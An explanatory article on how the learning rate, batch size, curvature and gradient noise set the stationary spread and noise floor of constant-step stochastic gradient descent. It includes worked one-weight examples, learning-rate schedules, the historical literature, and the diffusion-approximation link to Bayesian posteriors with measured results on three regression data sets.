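# How learning rate and batch size set the spread of constant-step stochastic gradient descent around a minimum

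## What stochastic gradient descent does with a fixed step

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and its close variants are the standard way to fit machine-learning models to data, including nearly all neural networks. SGD changes a model's parameters in many small steps, each computed from a few randomly chosen training examples. The person training the model chooses the learning rate, which scales every step, and the batch size, which is the number of examples used for each step. If the learning rate never changes, the parameters first approach a setting where the error is low and then keep moving around it for as long as training lasts. How widely they spread depends on the learning rate, the batch size, the shape of the error near its lowest point, and how much the examples differ from one another.

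### The update rule and the shape of the loss

The loss ℓᵢ(θ) measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on training example i. The training loss is the average over all N examples:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

Its gradient ∇L(θ) is the vector of slopes, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Full-batch gradient descent steps against this vector, which takes a pass over all N examples every time. SGD uses the average gradient gₜ of a mini-batch instead, meaning B examples drawn at random:

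θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ

Here η is the learning rate, B is the batch size, and θₜ is the parameter vector after t steps, called the iterate. An epoch is N/B steps, which together process N examples.

SGD can save a lot of computation. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016) gives the example of a training set made of ten copies of a smaller one. A full-batch step then takes ten times as much computation and goes in exactly the same direction, while an SGD step takes the same amount as before. The paper also compares SGD with a fixed learning rate to a full-batch method (L-BFGS) on a classification problem. SGD was far ahead over the first ten epochs, but it made most of its gain in the first one or two, after which progress slowed drastically. Given enough epochs, the full-batch method would have overtaken it.

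To see where the slowdown comes from, it helps to look at the loss close to a minimum, where a smooth loss is usually well approximated by a bowl. Measure θ from the minimum and the loss from its lowest value. Then

L(θ) = ½ θᵀHθ and ∇L(θ) = Hθ

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. With a single weight, it is one number, the curvature h. With many weights, each eigenvector of H is a direction in parameter space, and its eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along that direction. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness.

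Full-batch descent in this bowl multiplies the displacement along a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ at every step. With η = 0.1, a curvature of 1 gives a factor of 0.9, so the iterate approaches the minimum slowly. A curvature of 15 gives −0.5, so the iterate overshoots the minimum but lands closer to it. A curvature of 25 gives −1.5, and the displacement grows without limit. Full-batch descent therefore converges only when the sharpness is below 2/η.

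### The noise in a mini-batch gradient

Every example has the same chance of selection, so the mini-batch gradient equals the full gradient on average. What is left over is noise: gₜ = ∇L(θₜ) + ξₜ, where ξₜ has mean zero. Write C for the covariance of the gradient of a single randomly chosen example:

C(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ (∇ℓᵢ − ∇L)(∇ℓᵢ − ∇L)ᵀ

Averaging B independent draws divides the gradient noise covariance by B, from C to C/B. The typical size of the noise is proportional to the square root of the covariance, so a batch four times as large takes four times as much computation but only halves the noise.

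C/B is exact if the same example can enter a batch twice. Training code normally draws without replacement, and then the noise is a little smaller. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman (2026), in *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, give the exact factor, which replaces 1/B by

1/B − 1/N

(This holds if the sum in C is divided by N − 1 instead of N, which makes little difference unless the data set is very small.) With 50,000 examples and a batch of 128, the correction reduces the covariance by about a quarter of one per cent. With a batch of 25,000 it halves the covariance, and at B = N there is no noise. This is because the deviations ∇ℓᵢ − ∇L add up to zero over the whole training set, so more of them cancel when a batch contains more of the set.

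Batch size changes the scale of the noise but not its shape. If the gradients of single examples vary mostly along one direction, so does the mini-batch gradient, at any B below N. None of this requires the noise to be Gaussian. C depends on θ, so treating it as constant near the minimum is a simplification, which holds for some problems and fails badly for others. Another common simplification is to treat the batches as independent. Many training programs shuffle the data once per epoch and then work through it in order, which makes the batches within an epoch slightly dependent.

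### Why the iterates do not come to rest

In their survey, Bottou and colleagues use a problem from Bertsekas in which the loss on each training example is a one-dimensional bowl, with the minima of the bowls spaced evenly between −1 and 1. The average loss has its minimum at 0. Far to the left of −1, every example pushes the weight to the right, so SGD makes fast and certain progress. Between −1 and 1, which they call the "region of confusion", some examples push the weight left and others push it right.

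SGD can step away from a minimum because individual examples can have nonzero gradients there, even though the average gradient is zero. Suppose there are two training examples, with losses ℓ₁ = ½(θ − 1)² and ℓ₂ = ½(θ + 1)², and the batch size is one. The average loss is smallest at θ = 0, where the two gradients are −1 and +1. Full-batch descent starting at 0 would stay there, but SGD uses only one of the gradients at each step, so it moves to +η or −η.

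The exception is interpolation, in which one setting of θ minimises the loss of every example. Suppose two examples share a minimum at 0 but have curvatures 1 and 3. A mini-batch of one example has gradient θ or 3θ and the full gradient is 2θ, so the noise is ±θ, which shrinks with the distance to the minimum and vanishes there. With a small enough fixed step, the iterate converges to the minimum. Ma, Bassily and Belkin (2017), in *The Power of Interpolation*, connected this old observation with modern networks, many of which have more parameters than training examples and reach a training loss close to zero. They proved that under interpolation, fixed-step SGD converges exponentially fast, as full-batch descent does, if the losses are convex and their average has curvature bounded away from zero.

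*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Schliserman and Koren, 2026) drops the assumption that the curvature has a lower bound. It bounds the excess loss of the last iterate after T steps for any fixed η below 2/β, where β is an upper bound on the curvature of each single example's loss. The first term of the bound falls as 1/T, up to logarithmic factors. The second is proportional to η and to the variance of the single-example gradients at the minimum, so the residual error is small when the model fits the data almost perfectly. Both proofs require convex losses, which neural networks do not have. Many data sets also cannot be interpolated, for example because they contain identical inputs with different labels.

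### The stationary distribution

For the two bowls with minima at 1 and −1, setting η = ½ makes each step halve θ and then add or subtract ½ with equal probability. If many separate runs are spread evenly over the interval from −1 to 1, the halving squeezes them into the interval from −½ to ½. The random kick then moves half of them up, where they fill the interval from 0 to 1, and the other half down, where they fill the interval from −1 to 0. Together they cover the interval from −1 to 1 evenly again, so the distribution is unchanged even though almost every run has moved.

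A stationary distribution is one that a further SGD step leaves unchanged. In the example, runs that start elsewhere also approach this distribution, because each step halves the starting point's contribution to the position. After ten steps, a start at 5 contributes less than 0.005.

The same balance holds in a general bowl. The full gradient pulls the iterate towards the centre more strongly the farther away it is, while the kicks from the gradient noise are about equally strong everywhere. The kicks dominate near the minimum, so the runs spread out until the pull is strong enough to offset them. The spread, Σ, is the covariance of the resulting distribution (with one weight, its variance).

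A single run follows a jagged path that never settles, and at each step it gives only one point from the distribution. *Stochastic learning flow* (Schmid and Murray, 2026) derives equations for the mean and covariance of the parameters over an ensemble of runs, and tests them against many networks trained with different random batches. One long run in a stable bowl eventually gives the same information, because over time it visits each region in proportion to its probability under the stationary distribution. With η = 0.001 and curvature 1, a displacement takes on the order of a thousand steps to fade, so a few hundred consecutive iterates show much less scatter than the true spread.

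*Scaling Limits of Constant-Stepsize SGD at Flat Minima* (Zhang, Mao and Mukherjee, 2026) proves, for a class of convex losses and sufficiently small η, that a unique stationary distribution exists and that the iterates approach it geometrically. At an ordinary quadratic minimum, the distribution's width is of order √η, and its shape approaches a Gaussian as η shrinks (the flat distribution above belongs to a very large step). If the loss instead grows as the fourth power of the distance from the minimum, the width is of order η^¼. Ignoring constants, η = 0.0001 then gives a width of 0.1, compared with 0.01 at a quadratic minimum. These theorems do not cover neural networks, for which the stationary distribution is an assumption that experiments have to check.

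### Steps that shrink, and why training often avoids them

*A Stochastic Approximation Method* (Robbins and Monro, 1951) introduced both the method and the oldest remedy for its residual motion. The problem is to find the input level at which an experiment's average response equals a target, when each trial gives only a noisy response. A typical example is finding the dose to which a given share of test subjects reacts. After each trial, the rule moves the input by a small multiple of the gap between the target and the response. This is SGD when the response is the gradient and the target is zero. The paper also allows averaging a group of observations at the same level before moving, which is a mini-batch.

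Their multiples shrink over time. In today's usual form the conditions on the learning rate ηₜ at step t are

Σ ηₜ = ∞ and Σ ηₜ² < ∞

The first condition, that the learning rates have an infinite sum, lets the iterate travel any distance. If the sum were finite, the iterate could not reach the minimum from a start far enough away. The second condition, that the squares of the learning rates have a finite sum, keeps the total variance injected by the noise finite, so that the pull toward the minimum can eventually remove it. The sequence ηₜ = 1/t satisfies both conditions, while a constant learning rate satisfies only the first. (The 1951 paper has a slightly different first condition, which implies the infinite sum.) Under these conditions, and some on the response curve and the noise, Robbins and Monro proved that the mean squared distance to the solution goes to zero from any starting point.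 In the two-bowl example, steps of 1/t make θ the running average of random draws of +1 and −1, so its typical distance from 0 is 0.01 after 10,000 steps and keeps falling.

Shrinking the steps reduces the noise but also slows progress toward the minimum. Bottou and colleagues cite a noiseless one-variable bowl with curvature 0.2, where step sizes of 1/t leave the iterate more than 0.01 from the minimum after a billion steps. That schedule is designed for more curvature than the bowl has, so the distance shrinks only about as fast as t^(−0.2). They also describe a common compromise, which is to hold the learning rate fixed until progress stalls, cut it, and repeat. Each time the rate halves, the next stage needs about twice as many steps.

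Developers now typically train large language models on a warmup–stable–decay schedule, in which the learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run and drops at the end. According to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), the constant phase often lasts weeks or months. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese and English models, gives a practical reason for this schedule. Decaying throughout requires a fixed stopping point, but the developers' token budget might change and they had to compare checkpoints at several scales. A constant rate let them branch off a short decay wherever they needed a finished model. In their trial with a smaller stand-in model, long final decays also beat the usual gradual (cosine) decay at 500,000 steps.

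Removing the noise does not always help. Many developers of image-generating diffusion models keep the learning rate constant and evaluate a running average of the weights, which smooths out much of the motion. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA*, branched a final decay off such a run at five points. The decay improved the images at four of them and made them slightly worse at the fifth. It gave the steadiest weights of all the recipes compared, but it also weakened further progress. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) omits the final decay. Language models with 1 and 8 billion parameters whose learning rate stayed constant to the end did better after fine-tuning and sat in flatter regions of the loss. Large runs like these mostly use adaptive variants of SGD that rescale the step for each weight,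 so results for plain SGD apply to them only in part.

With a constant learning rate, the width of the stationary distribution depends on η, B, H and C. For small steps, the learning rate η and batch size B affect the width only through their ratio η/B. The width determines the noise floor, which is the average loss above the minimum that remains however long training lasts.

The width becomes infinite when the sharpness is too high for the learning rate η. Full-batch descent diverges once the sharpness exceeds 2/η, and Schmid and Murray find that differences in curvature between batches lower this threshold for SGD.

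The spread also affects which solution training finds. A neural network has many minima, some narrow and some wide. In Schmid and Murray's equations, the average of the runs descends the training loss plus half the trace of ΣH. This extra term grows with both the spread and the curvature, so it pushes the runs towards flatter regions.

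## One weight in a quadratic bowl

Suppose a model with a single weight θ estimates the mean of a data set whose numbers have variance 4. If the loss on each number xᵢ is ½(θ − xᵢ)², the average loss is a quadratic bowl with curvature 1 and its minimum at the mean. The gradient on one example is θ − xᵢ, so the gradient on a mini-batch of B examples is θ minus the mean, plus a sampling error with variance 4/B. In most problems the gradient noise changes with θ, but here it is constant, so a few lines of algebra give the whole stationary behaviour.

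In the general one-weight case the loss is L(θ) = ½hθ². The gradient noise ξ has mean zero and variance σ²/B, where σ² is the noise variance for a single example (the one number that C reduces to when there is one weight). An SGD step is then

θₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηh)θₜ − ηξₜ

The first term shrinks the old displacement and the second adds a fresh kick.

### The exact spread

Take many independent runs and let Vₜ be the variance of θ across them after t steps. The new batch has nothing to do with the current position, so the variances of the two terms add. Multiplying a random quantity by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of that constant, which gives

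Vₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηh)²Vₜ + η²σ²/B

In the stationary distribution the variance is the same before and after a step, so both V's equal the spread Σ. Collecting the terms in Σ gives

Σ · (1 − (1 − ηh)²) = η²σ²/B

The bracket multiplies out to ηh(2 − ηh). One factor of η cancels, and

Σ = ησ² / (B·h·(2 − ηh))

The derivation uses only the variance of the noise, so the noise need not be Gaussian. We can check the formula on the two bowls with minima at 1 and −1, where the noise is a coin flip between +1 and −1, with h = 1, σ² = 1, B = 1 and η = ½. The formula gives ⅓, which matches the variance of the weight's uniform distribution between −1 and 1.

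Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2021), in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derived this result as a special case of a formula for any number of weights. To test it, they set h = 1 and the noise variance to 1, ran 10,000 independent copies of SGD for 1,000 steps at each learning rate, and measured the variance of the final weights. The exact formula matched the measurements over the whole range of learning rates for which the variance stays finite.

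### How long the start takes to fade

The average position across runs follows the same recursion without the noise, so after t steps it is (1 − ηh)ᵗ times the starting displacement. For small ηh this is close to e^(−ηht), so about 37 per cent of the starting displacement is left after 1/(ηh) steps. This number of steps is called the relaxation time. With h = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, it is ten steps.

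The shrinking factor 1 − ηh also determines how quickly a single run loses its dependence on earlier positions. Pflug (1983), in *On the Determination of the Step Size in Stochastic Quasigradient Methods*, observed that the stationary iterates form a first-order autoregressive process, in which two iterates s steps apart have correlation (1 − ηh)ˢ. At ηh = 1 the factor is zero, so each new position depends only on the latest step's noise. Beyond 1 the factor is negative, and the weight tends to land on the opposite side of the minimum. At ηh = 1.9, consecutive iterates have a correlation of −0.9, and the influence of the starting point fades as slowly as it does at ηh = 0.1. The estimate of 1/(ηh) steps for this fading is useless there, since it gives about half a step.

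### The ratio rule and where it fails

When ηh is much smaller than 2, the bracket (2 − ηh) is nearly 2 and the spread becomes

Σ ≈ ησ² / (2Bh)

This is the ratio rule. The learning rate and the batch size appear only as η/B, so doubling both should leave the spread as it was. To see how well this works, take h = 1 and σ² = 4, as in the mean-guessing problem, and keep η/B at 1/320:

| η | B | Variance added per step, η²σ²/B | Share of variance removed per step | Exact spread | Small-step formula |
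|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 32 | 0.00125 | 19% | 0.0066 | 0.00625 |
| 0.4 | 128 | 0.005 | 64% | 0.0078 | 0.00625 |
| 1.9 | 608 | 0.02375 | 19% | 0.125 | 0.00625 |

The spread is the variance added per step divided by the share removed. At a fixed ratio η/B, the added variance grows in proportion to η. The share removed is 2ηh − (ηh)². The ratio rule drops the squared term, so the share removed also grows in proportion to η and the two effects cancel. With the squared term included, the share removed peaks at ηh = 1, where a step removes the old displacement completely. It falls back to zero at ηh = 2, because larger steps overshoot and carry more of the displacement to the other side. Each step removes 19 per cent of the variance in both the first and last rows of the table, but it adds nineteen times as much variance in the last row as in the first.

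The ratio rule underestimates the spread by a factor of 1/(1 − ηh/2). The true spread is 5 per cent above the small-step value at ηh = 0.1, 25 per cent above it at 0.4, twice as large at 1 and twenty times as large at 1.9. Keeping the error below 10 per cent requires ηh below about 0.18. Liu and colleagues call the small-step formula acceptable for ηh below 1, but that limit is loose, because the true spread is nearly twice the formula's value just below it. A larger batch can offset the extra spread, but the ratio rule underestimates the batch size needed. With η = 1.9, a spread of 0.00625 requires a batch of 12,160 examples, while the rule gives 608.

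At ηh = 2 the shrinking factor is −1, so each step flips the displacement without reducing it, and the variance grows by η²σ²/B per step indefinitely. Above 2 it grows exponentially. Full-batch descent has the same stability limit, η = 2/h. A larger batch slows the growth at ηh = 2 but doesn't stop it. The limit is independent of B only because the noise is the same everywhere; when the curvature varies between batches, SGD becomes unstable at a smaller learning rate.

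The diffusion approximation, which replaces the steps with a continuous random motion, gives the small-step spread at every learning rate and so has no stability limit. Schmid and Murray identify this as a general defect of such approximations. Their own equation for the covariance keeps a term of the form ηHΣH, which for one weight is the squared term that the ratio rule leaves out. This term restores the instability at curvature 2/η.

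### The noise floor

A weight that keeps moving costs some loss on average. Since L = ½hθ², the average loss in the stationary distribution is ½hΣ, which gives the noise floor

ησ² / (2B(2 − ηh))

For the three settings in the table, the floors are 0.0033, 0.0039 and 0.0625. When the steps are small, the floor is close to ησ²/(4B), which does not depend on the curvature. A steeper bowl holds the weight in a narrower range, but the same distance from the minimum adds more loss, and the two effects cancel.

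*Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* gives an upper bound on the floor for strongly convex losses in general. In the one-weight bowl, this bound is ησ²/(2B) for learning rates up to 1/h. It equals the true floor at η = 1/h and is about twice the true floor when η is much smaller than 1/h.

The floor falls as the learning rate shrinks only because SGD multiplies the noise, as well as the gradient, by the learning rate. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) derives the floor for a kick of any variance ω² added directly to the weight, which is ω²/(2η(2 − ηh)). If ω² stays fixed while η shrinks, the floor rises without limit, because the pull toward the minimum weakens while the kicks stay the same size. If ω² is proportional to η, as in the sampling method Langevin dynamics, the floor approaches a constant. In SGD ω² is η²σ²/B, so the floor goes to zero with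 η.

### Speed against accuracy

Write F for the noise floor and L₀ for the loss at the start. The expected loss after t steps is

F + (1 − ηh)²ᵗ (L₀ − F)

*Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2019) builds on this formula. The gap between the loss and its floor shrinks at twice the rate of the displacement, because the loss depends on the square of the distance. The loss can also approach the floor from below. When Liu and colleagues started runs exactly at the minimum, the average loss over 50,000 runs rose as the exact formula predicts, and the continuous approximation underestimated the rise.

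Up to η = 1/h, a higher learning rate speeds up convergence but raises the floor. With h = 1, σ² = 4 and B = 32, η = 0.01 gives a relaxation time of 100 steps and a floor of 0.0003. At η = 0.1, these are 10 steps and 0.0033. At η = 1, the starting point has no effect after one step, but the floor is 0.0625. Above 1/h, convergence slows and the floor keeps rising, so a single weight never benefits from a learning rate beyond 1/h. With many weights, the same learning rate applies to directions with different curvatures, and it can exceed 1/h in the steepest ones.

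Raising the batch size lowers the floor without slowing the approach per step, but each step uses more examples. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) compares training methods at a fixed budget of examples, where a larger batch improves each gradient but leaves fewer updates. In the mean-guessing problem, suppose the weight starts at a distance of 5 from the minimum, where the loss is 12.5, and the budget is 320 examples. Ten steps with B = 32 and η = 0.4 bring the expected loss down to 0.016, while one step with B = 320 and the same η brings it down only to 4.5. At the start, the gradient is 5 and the noise in a batch of 32 has a standard deviation of about 0.35, so averaging ten times as many examples improves the first step very little.

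Zhang and colleagues extend the one-weight formula to neural networks by treating the loss as a sum of many separate one-weight bowls, each with its own curvature and noise. They found that this noisy quadratic model reproduces many of the effects of batch size on real training, and it runs in seconds. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) builds on it to predict how well large models will perform.

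### Lowering the floor during training

Since noise matters little far from the minimum and is all that matters near it, the obvious plan is to start with large steps and cut them later. Take the same start, with L₀ = 12.5 and B = 32, and divide the learning rate by ten twice:

| Learning rate | Steps | Expected loss at the end of the stage | Floor for this learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10 | 0.0161 | 0.0156 |
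| 0.04 | 50 | 0.00153 | 0.00128 |
| 0.004 | 500 | 0.000151 | 0.000125 |

In the first stage, each step multiplies the gap between the expected loss and its steady level by 0.36, so almost none of the initial gap remains after ten steps. Ninety more steps at a learning rate of 0.4 would lower the expected loss by only about 0.0005. The first cut in the learning rate lowers the level that the expected loss approaches, and the loss then halves within ten steps. The third stage takes ten times as many steps as the second because its relaxation time is ten times as long.

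A constant learning rate does worse than the schedule over the same 560 steps. At a rate of 0.4 the loss levels off at 0.0156, and at 0.004 it is still 0.14 because the effect of the starting point has not yet decayed. The best constant rate for a run of this length, about 0.0115, gives a final loss of 0.00039, more than twice the schedule's.

Growing the batch gives nearly the same result as the schedule in the table. With η held at 0.4, ten steps at B = 32, five at B = 320 and five at B = 3,200 bring the expected loss to 0.000165. Both schedules use 17,920 examples, but this one makes 20 updates instead of 560, which saves time if a large batch can be processed in parallel. Its slightly higher loss comes mostly from the factor (2 − ηh), which is further from 2 when η stays at 0.4.

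In a real run nobody can see the expected loss or the floor, so it is hard to tell when to cut. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* sketches a rule that halves the learning rate once the expected loss is within twice the floor, which explains why such schedules work but cannot be applied directly. Pflug's advice was to cut when the steady drift has died out and only random motion is left, and he proposed a way to detect this. While the weight is still approaching the minimum, successive stochastic gradients mostly have the same sign, so their product is positive on average. In the stationary distribution the average product is negative, because a kick to one side produces a pull back from it at the next step. For one weight it equals

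−ηhσ² / (B(2 − ηh))

Pflug's rule compares the observed products with their expected value under the stationary distribution. It needs no extra loss evaluations, but a single product is very noisy, so a reliable test needs many.

The learning rate can also fall smoothly. Hu and colleagues solve the one-weight case for the schedule ηₜ = η/(2 + tηh), under which the average displacement and the variance both fall as 1/t. In the example above, with η = 0.4, the expected loss after 560 steps is 0.00074, about five times as high as with the step schedule. Most of this loss comes from the weight's starting displacement, because the steps begin to shrink while the weight is still far from the minimum.

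Colomban, Bach and Schaipp (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk of Learning-Rate Schedules for Least-Squares Regression with Discretely Distributed Features*, study how much a final decay helps on a harder problem, with many directions whose curvatures fall off as a power law. With a constant rate, their noise floor has the same form as the one above, with the sum of all the curvatures in place of h. When the learning rate is tuned to the length of the run, ending with a linear decay over any fixed fraction of the run makes the loss fall as a faster power of the number of steps than a constant rate does. The length of the decay changes only the constant in front, which is smallest when the rate falls linearly from beginning to end. They also prove that, up to a critical batch size, the best achievable loss depends on the batch size and the number of steps only through their product, the number of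 examples. The two schedules of 17,920 examples show this on a small scale.

### Early descriptions

It is hard to say who discovered this first. Kaniovskii treated constant-step methods in *A limit theorem for processes of stochastic optimization and estimation* (1981), before Pflug wrote. Pflug presented the one-weight bowl as an instructive example while developing his step-size rule, and gave its exact asymptotic variance, including the factor that the small-step formula drops. His later *Stochastic Minimization with Constant Step-Size* (1986) covers the asymptotic and stationary distributions of the iterates.

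Pflug's 1983 paper also includes a V-shaped loss, α|θ|, for comparison. The slope of this loss stays equally steep near the minimum, so the weight keeps jumping across the minimum even without noise. If the noise is symmetric, the average distance from the minimum is ηα/2 + ησ²/(2Bα). A larger batch reduces only the second term, so the ratio η/B does not determine the distance, no matter how small the steps are.

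The statisticians mostly wanted to eliminate the fluctuations, but the physicists Heskes and Kappen, in *Learning processes in neural networks* (1991), had a reason to keep them. They were interested in networks that keep learning as animals do, and a network whose learning rate has fallen to zero cannot follow a changing environment. They described an ensemble of learning networks by a probability distribution over the weights and derived equations for its mean and covariance. For small learning rates, the squared error from fluctuations is proportional to the learning rate and the response time is inversely proportional to it, so halving the response time doubles this error.

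One of their examples is equivalent to the mean-guessing problem. A single neuron moves its weight a fraction η of the way to each input it receives, and the variance of the weight settles at η/(2 − η) times the variance of the inputs. They then let the mean of the inputs move at a constant speed. The weight trails the mean by the speed per step divided by η, so a low learning rate can do as much harm as a high one. When the mean moves slowly, the best learning rate grows as the two-thirds power of the speed. If the mean in the example with B = 32 moved by 0.01 per step, the best learning rate would be about 0.14, and the weight would trail by 0.07 on average.

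Heskes and Kappen assumed random intervals between learning steps, which let them use continuous-time equations without requiring small steps. But Schmid and Murray point out that this assumption gives even noise-free descent some spread, because different runs have made different numbers of updates by a given time.

In *Weight Space Probability Densities in Stochastic Learning* (1992), Leen and Moody worked with the probability density of the weights after each discrete step. They solved for its equilibrium in the diffusion approximation for a linear model with one weight, trained on noisy targets. The equilibrium density has heavier tails than a Gaussian because the gradient noise in that problem grows with the distance from the minimum. It becomes Gaussian only for very small steps, with variance η/2 times the variance of the target noise. The formula ησ²/(2Bh) gives the same variance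 for this problem with B = 1. The density matched a histogram of 200,000 simulated weights at a learning rate of 0.005 and a curvature of 4.

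## Constant-step SGD on three regression data sets

In a model with several weights, the curvature and the gradient noise can both differ from one direction to another. The spread Σ is then a matrix that holds the variance along each direction and the correlations between directions. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, derived an equation for this matrix and tested it on three public data sets:

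| Data set | Examples | Features | Model | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 4,898 | 11 | Linear regression | 100 |
| Protein structure | 45,730 | 8 | Linear regression | 100 |
| Skin segmentation | 245,057 | 3 | Logistic regression | 10,000 |

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of the features, and logistic regression turns such a sum into the probability that a yes-or-no answer is yes. With the quadratic penalty on the weights that Mandt and colleagues added, both have a loss with a single minimum, around which SGD settles. They wanted to use the residual motion around this minimum by tuning SGD so that its stationary distribution shows how uncertain the fitted weights are.

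### Replacing the steps with a diffusion

Their equation rests on four assumptions:

1. The gradient noise is Gaussian with covariance C/B. A mini-batch gradient averages many independent draws, so the central limit theorem makes this plausible for large batches.
2. C is the same everywhere in the region that the iterates visit.
3. The steps are small enough that a continuous motion can stand in for them.
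4. In that region the loss is a bowl, ½θᵀHθ, with positive curvature in every direction.

Under these assumptions SGD becomes a stochastic differential equation, in which the time t counts steps:

dθ = −ηHθ dt + (η/√B) A dW, where AAᵀ = C

The first term is the drift due to the full gradient. In the second, dW is the increment of Brownian motion, whose coordinates are independent Gaussians with variance dt, and the matrix A gives the noise its covariance C. This equation is the diffusion approximation of SGD. Near a minimum it describes an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, which physicists introduced in 1930 to model a particle subject to random collisions and a steady restoring force. The stationary distribution of this process is a Gaussian centred on the minimum.

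In a short time dt the pull lowers the covariance by η(HΣ + ΣH)dt, and the kicks raise it by (η²/B)C dt. The two balance when

ΣH + HΣ = (η/B)C

To solve this, use the eigenvectors of H as coordinates. The entry of Σ for directions i and j is then ηCᵢⱼ / (B(λᵢ + λⱼ)), where λᵢ is the curvature along direction i. If C and H share eigenvectors, the entries with i ≠ j vanish and the variance along each direction is

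Σᵢ = ηcᵢ / (2Bλᵢ)

where cᵢ is the noise variance of one example along that direction. This is the small-step formula for one weight, applied to each direction separately. Even without shared eigenvectors, η and B affect only the overall size of Σ, so the ratio rule holds exactly within the diffusion approximation.

The Gaussian assumption is unnecessary when the steps are small. Chen, Mou and Maguluri (2021), in *Stationary Behavior of Constant Stepsize SGD Type Algorithms*, studied smooth losses whose curvature has a positive lower bound, with independent noise of any shape and a fixed covariance. As η goes to zero, the distribution of the distance from the minimum divided by √η approaches a Gaussian whose covariance solves the same matrix equation, provided that a certain integral equation has only one solution. With tiny steps, each position is the sum of very many noise terms, so only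 the mean and variance of the noise still matter.

For losses that are not quadratic near the minimum, Chen and colleagues propose choosing the width w so that w times the gradient at distance w, divided by η, stays finite and nonzero as η shrinks. If the loss grows as the fourth power of the distance, the gradient at w is proportional to w³, so w is of order η^¼. This agrees with the width that Zhang, Mao and Mukherjee proved for such losses.

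Zantedeschi and Muthuraman explain that if B is fixed and η goes to zero, the path of SGD converges to smooth, noiseless descent, because the gradient noise contributes variance of order η/B. The noise remains in the limit only if we multiply the distance from that path by √(B/η). The diffusion describes this rescaled distance, which follows an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process near the minimum.

### When the noise follows the curvature

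The shape of the spread depends on how C compares with H. For linear regression with the loss ½(y − xᵀθ)² on each example, the Hessian is the average of xxᵀ over the training set. At the minimum, the gradient on one example is −rx, where r is the residual (the part of y that the model fails to predict), so C is the average of r²xxᵀ. If the size of the residuals is unrelated to x, then C = s²H, where s² is the variance of the residuals. The loss is steeper and the single-example gradients vary more in directions where the features are larger.

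With C = s²H, the diffusion approximation gives a variance of ηs²/(2B) in every direction, regardless of curvature. In a direction with ten times the curvature, the gradient pulls the iterates back ten times as strongly, but the noise variance is also ten times as large, so the two effects cancel. If the noise variance were the same in every direction, the spread would be narrower in steep directions and wider in flat ones.

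C can also equal H exactly. Suppose the loss on each example is the negative log of the probability that a model assigns to it. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman point out that if the model is correctly specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters generated the data, then C equals H at that setting. The probabilities of all possible outcomes sum to one for every θ, and differentiating this sum twice shows that the covariance of the single-example gradients equals the average curvature of the losses, known as the Fisher information. This equality holds for population averages, so a finite training set satisfies it only approximately, and it can fail away from the true parameters.

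The equality C = H also fails when the model is wrong. The squared loss above corresponds to assuming residuals of variance 1, but the data in the mean-guessing problem have variance 4, so C = 4H and the two matrices are still proportional. If the residuals are larger for examples with large features, C is more elongated than H and the spread is no longer round.

### The posterior as a target

In Bayesian statistics, the posterior is a probability distribution that describes the uncertainty about a model's parameters after seeing the data. It combines a prior (a distribution chosen before seeing any data) with the probability the model assigns to the data. Mandt and colleagues define the loss so that the posterior is proportional to e^(−NL(θ)). Near the minimum, the posterior is then a Gaussian with covariance H⁻¹/N, which narrows as the data set grows and is widest along the flattest directions.

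For SGD to sample from this posterior, Σ would have to equal H⁻¹/N. Putting that into the matrix equation gives

C = (2B/(ηN)) I

where I is the identity matrix. A single learning rate can therefore reproduce the posterior only if the gradient noise is round. For a correctly specified model the noise has the shape of H, so SGD spreads equally in all directions while the posterior does not.

The best a single rate can do is a compromise. Mandt and colleagues measure the mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the stationary distribution to the posterior, which is zero only if the two are identical. Part of it grows in proportion to η/B and penalises too much spread. Another part contains −log(η/B) and penalises too little. The sum is smallest at

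η = 2(B/N) · D/Tr C

where D is the number of weights and Tr C is the total noise variance of one example. At this rate the variance of the iterates, divided by the posterior variance, averages 1 over the directions. With C = H and curvatures 1 and 19, the ratio is 0.1 in the flat direction and 1.9 in the sharp one, and the divergence is 0.83.

Replacing η with a matrix, called a preconditioner, can bring SGD closer to the posterior by scaling the step differently in different directions. Under the four assumptions, the matrix 2(B/N)C⁻¹ gives exactly the posterior, because it cancels the shape of the noise. This matrix is impractical for models with many weights, so Mandt and colleagues derived a diagonal version that gives each weight its own rate, 2B/(N·Cₖₖ) for weight k. They estimated C during the run from the difference between the gradient of one example in the batch and the gradient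 of the whole batch.

### Measured spreads and divergences

Mandt and colleagues ran SGD at the rates from their theory, measured the covariance of the iterates, and compared it with the solution of the matrix equation. The two agreed very well in plots along the posterior's widest and narrowest directions. The full matrices for all 11 features of the wine data also matched closely. Liu and colleagues disagree about the published plots, saying that the predicted distributions generally deviate from the experiments.

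The next test was the distance between the iterates and the posterior. Mandt and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to the iterates of each method and computed its divergence from a Gaussian approximation of the posterior:

| Method | Wine | Protein | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, one learning rate | 18.7 | 1000.9 | 0.471 |
| SGD, diagonal preconditioner | 14.0 | 678.4 | 0.921 |
| SGD, full preconditioner | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.005 |
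| Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics | 2.9 | 4.5 | 0.905 |
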